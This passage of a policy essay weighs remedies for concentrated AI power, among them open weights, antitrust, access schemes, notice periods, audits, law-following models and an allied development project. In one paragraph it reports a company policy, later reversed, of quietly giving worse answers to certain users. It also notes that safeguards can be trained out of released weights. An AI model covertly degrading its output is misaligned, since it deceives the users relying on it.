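Critics of open-weight release object that nobody can take the model back from criminals either. Anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out of them, and the developer has no record of how the model is used afterward. If a closed model turns out to help people make a biological weapon, the developer can shut it off the same day, whereas the developer of an open model can only warn people.

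In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. But he argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in aviation and medicine, and that this takes many researchers who are free to challenge a firm's assumptions. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private lab. He concedes that its budget would never match those of the largest labs.

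His reply is a good argument for giving more researchers access, but a weaker one for publishing weights to everyone, since a commons could vet its members. A more direct reply to the misuse objection is that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. Defenders can use that time to repair software with the stronger model before attackers get an equivalent. The delay gives little protection against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than patching software. A sensible policy might therefore fund open models in general but withhold those that give real help with weapons, if testers can reliably identify them.

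Open weights also depend on someone paying to develop the next model. The Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models could stop releasing their weights when it suits them or their government, and states that relied on the old models would slowly fall behind.

### Competition law

Antitrust law targets concentration directly. Authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts or break up a company. Splitting OpenAI into two equal firms would lower the concentration index for the five leading American developers from about 2,200 to about 1,800. The same index calculated by country would stay at 10,000, because both halves would still be American. A foreign ministry might get a better price but would be no safer from an order like the one in June.

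Competition cases are also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, restricting its exclusive deals but refusing to make it sell its Chrome browser. During those almost five years, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers may help dependent states more than a break-up would. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers leave and phases out the fees for switching. In the earlier example of a government cut off by its AI supplier, switching in six months instead of 18 reduced the loss by two-thirds without changing who owns the supplier. But staff who have rebuilt their work around one model still have to learn another, which is harder than moving files.

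### Deciding who gets access, and who can end it

At the G7 summit in Évian, which opened three days after the June order, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models. A partner could be a country or a company, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the idea a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

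The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the summit left the scheme under discussion, and that the leaders' joint statement asked officials to study AI's effects on finance, productivity and jobs. ENISA negotiated its access to Mythos 5 separately with Anthropic.

Such a scheme would replace a firm's private list with one that governments had agreed on. The United States would give up some freedom to act, and countries outside the club would gain nothing. The scheme would be hard to enforce because a president who can cut off foreigners with one letter can do the same to trusted partners. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, French President Emmanuel Macron gave Washington a commercial reason to keep its word when he said that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment. He has a point, but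 a government that believes it faces an emergency may not care much about sales.

A dependent state could also ask for notice and a right of appeal before a firm cuts off its service. The firm would have to give reasons and keep the service running while an independent arbitrator heard the case. In the earlier example, six months' notice would reduce the government's loss from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion. If the government had a substitute it could bring into use within a month, one month's notice would eliminate the loss.

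The Indian refiner Nayara had something close to an appeal in its lawsuit against Microsoft.

A required notice period would also protect customers who abuse the service. When Microsoft found evidence that an Israeli intelligence unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance, a six-month notice rule would have required it to keep providing the service for six more months. A contract could make an exception for serious abuse, but the company and the customer would argue about what counts as serious. Customers should at least know when a service has changed. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

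No contract can require an American firm to defy a US government order, so a notice requirement would mainly restrain the firm's own decisions. A copy of the model on the customer's own machines offers more protection. The Pentagon had such copies of Claude, and an ally could ask for the same terms. But the firm would face a greater risk of theft, the US government would have to allow the export, and the copy would soon be outdated.

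Cotra wants firms to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that no company has a powerful system to itself. Such a rule would matter more the faster AI improves, because even a short delay before release would then leave customers far behind the firm.

This rule is difficult to apply because some models are dangerous to sell. In its simplest form, it would have forced Anthropic to choose in April between releasing Mythos Preview to everyone and not using it. Selling only to vetted buyers would reduce the danger, but someone would again have to choose the buyers. A firm could also nominally comply by charging a price nobody would pay, or by selling the model without the tools that made it so useful inside the company.

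### Binding duties and promises

At the Évian summit, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Most of what governments have obtained from the labs so far is voluntary.

The EU has the broadest binding powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission may hesitate to use these powers against American firms if it fears Washington's reaction. Its strongest measure, having a model withdrawn, would also affect European users in the same way as the June order.

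In the United States, an Illinois law requires outside audits, but these can still fail. An auditor that depends on fees from the firm it audits has a reason to be lenient, as Arthur Andersen was with Enron. An auditor that sees only finished models will miss what the firm does with unfinished ones. Congress can also override a state law.

Belfield describes how national rules could go further in stages. Firms would first have to notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. To find secret runs, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job would respond late or not at all, and the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. Firms would comply because the government could otherwise stop them from accumulating advanced chips. Belfield accepts that his proposals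 would be much less compelling if frontier training no longer needed enormous data centres, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many sites.

The firms that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A firm that missed the deadline would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not break any law.

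Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company is also voluntary. With the same access as employees, they could see a dangerous model months before the public did, and could notice if executives kept a stronger one for themselves. But the company would have to trust them with its trade secrets. The evaluators would be far more useful if the law let them warn officials without the company's permission and barred the company from dismissing them for it.

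Some companies have offered the public a share of the profits. Anthropic has proposed a public benefit fund holding some of its shares, and Elon Musk has suggested giving every American child a share in SpaceX. In *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty*, published in The Korea Times, Columbia University law professor Katharina Pistor objects that Anthropic would own and control its fund, and asks whether Musk's shares would carry voting rights. Her objection is sound about control, because receiving money does not let anyone overrule a board, though it might still reduce inequality.

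Another way to make firms answerable is to train their models to put the law above the company's orders. Such a model would refuse an executive's order to hack a ministry or rig an election, much as some Soviet forces refused the coup plotters' orders in 1991. Cotra recommends this, and it need not conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", since the model would refuse only unlawful orders. The Pentagon might still object to software judging what is lawful during an operation.

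The rule also leaves open whose law the model should obey. A model that follows American law could lawfully help an American agency break into a Brazilian one. A government that controls the legislature can change the law, and the model would then follow the new law. An outsider would also struggle to prove that the firm had not kept a second copy of the model without the rule.

### Taking development into public hands

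The US government could buy or seize the leading firms, though Belfield thinks either is very unlikely. Buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political resistance. The government has also had little practice running large industries in recent decades. Technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a seizure that frightened investors could crash the whole stock market.

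A president would probably need authorization from Congress to take over an AI company. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them without Congress's approval.

Belfield prefers a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would pool their money and chips to train frontier models together. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at three levels according to how much they paid. A pilot project would order the next generation of chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current one. If the pilot went well, the partners would expand it and fold the remaining private projects into it. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by American security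 agencies.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects from first to third on seven criteria.

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on everything except security and feasibility. He ranks a national project below private firms on racing, peace and misuse, and thinks public ownership helps only if several governments share it. These are one person's judgments, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate rather than resolve it.

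Belfield argues that rivals would fear a surprise attack less, because the United States would have to persuade its partners first. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies free to give their views and to leave if they object. Leaving would give them little leverage once their money was in data centres on American soil. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but Belfield notes that they had no say in its decisions and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

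Allies have some leverage beforehand. The Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan makes the chips. Allies could threaten to build a rival project without the United States, but Belfield doubts they would go through with it, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection.

The proposal would also leave China out. Belfield counts the allies' clear lead as an advantage, because a project without close rivals could take its time over safety. But Beijing might see that lead as the large, sudden shift in power that makes an early attack worthwhile. He would offer rivals redacted test results and eventually seek agreements with them, and those agreements might do more for peace than which countries belong to the project. The F-35 also became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield made the proposal in 2024, before the June order gave allies reason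 to doubt they would keep their access.

### More rivals or fewer

Adding competitors makes it harder for one firm to dominate, but gives each firm more reason to skip tests and release first. Merging all the firms into one public project removes that pressure but puts all the power in one place. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated the dangers of competitive pressure and concentrated power about equally.

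The choice between a single public project and competing firms depends on both the risk of a careless disaster and the risk of someone using AI to seize lasting power. As an invented example, suppose the public project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster through carelessness, while each of four competing firms has a 2% chance and each of twelve has a 3% chance. Suppose also that the chance of a lasting seizure of power falls as the number of developers grows, and that all these events are independent.

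| | One public project | Four firms | Twelve firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one disaster | 1% | 7.8% | 30.6% |
| Someone seizes lasting power | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Either | 10.9% | 10.5% | 31.3% |

One project and four firms carry almost the same total risk. If courts, a free press and a divided command could halve the public project's risk of abuse, its total would fall to 6%. If a binding safety standard kept each of the four firms at a 1% chance of disaster, their total would fall to 6.8%. The quality of the checks on developers therefore matters more here than the choice between one project and four firms. Twelve firms would be a high risk with or without the standard, because even at 1% each, the chance of at least one disaster would be 11.4%.

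A safety standard that covers only one country is hard to maintain, since that country's firms will complain that foreign rivals can move faster. The US-China incident channel does not solve this problem, because it deals with accidents, not the pace of development.

Some remedies avoid much of the trade-off because they spread the use of AI without adding a competitor at the frontier. A tested backup, a slightly older open-weight model or a right to be given notice makes a government less dependent and gives the leading firms little extra reason to hurry. Cotra's rule avoids less of the trade-off, because selling each new model promptly would help rivals study it and keep the race close. The gigafactories would add to the race only if someone used them to build a European frontier model, which von der Leyen no longer considers necessary.

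| Remedy | What it targets | Status in late 2026 | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Dependence | EU call still open | Tens of billions of dollars | Chips remain American |
| Sovereign cloud rules | Dependence | EU bill | Fewer suppliers | Most government data stays at level 1 |
| Open weights | Dependence | In use | No recall after misuse | Developers stop publishing |
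| Antitrust | Concentration | Binding but slow | Years in court | New firms answer to the same government |
| Trusted partners | Leverage | G7 discussed it in June | Excludes other states | Washington cuts partners off anyway |
| Notice and appeal | Leverage | Proposal | Slower action against abuse | Home government overrides it |
| Sale of internal models | Exclusive access | Proposal | Spreads dangerous models | Prohibitive prices |
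| EU powers and audits | Secrecy, unsafe models | Binding | Compliance, trade secrets | Timid regulators, lenient auditors |
| Accord and evaluators | Secrecy, unsafe models | Promises | Trade secrets | Firms change their minds |
| Law-following models | Abuse by executives | Proposal | Refusals at bad moments | A secret copy without the rule |
| Nationalisation | Private control | Unlikely | Trillions of dollars | Government abuses the power |
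| Allied partnership | Private and national control | Proposal | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Allies pay but do not decide |
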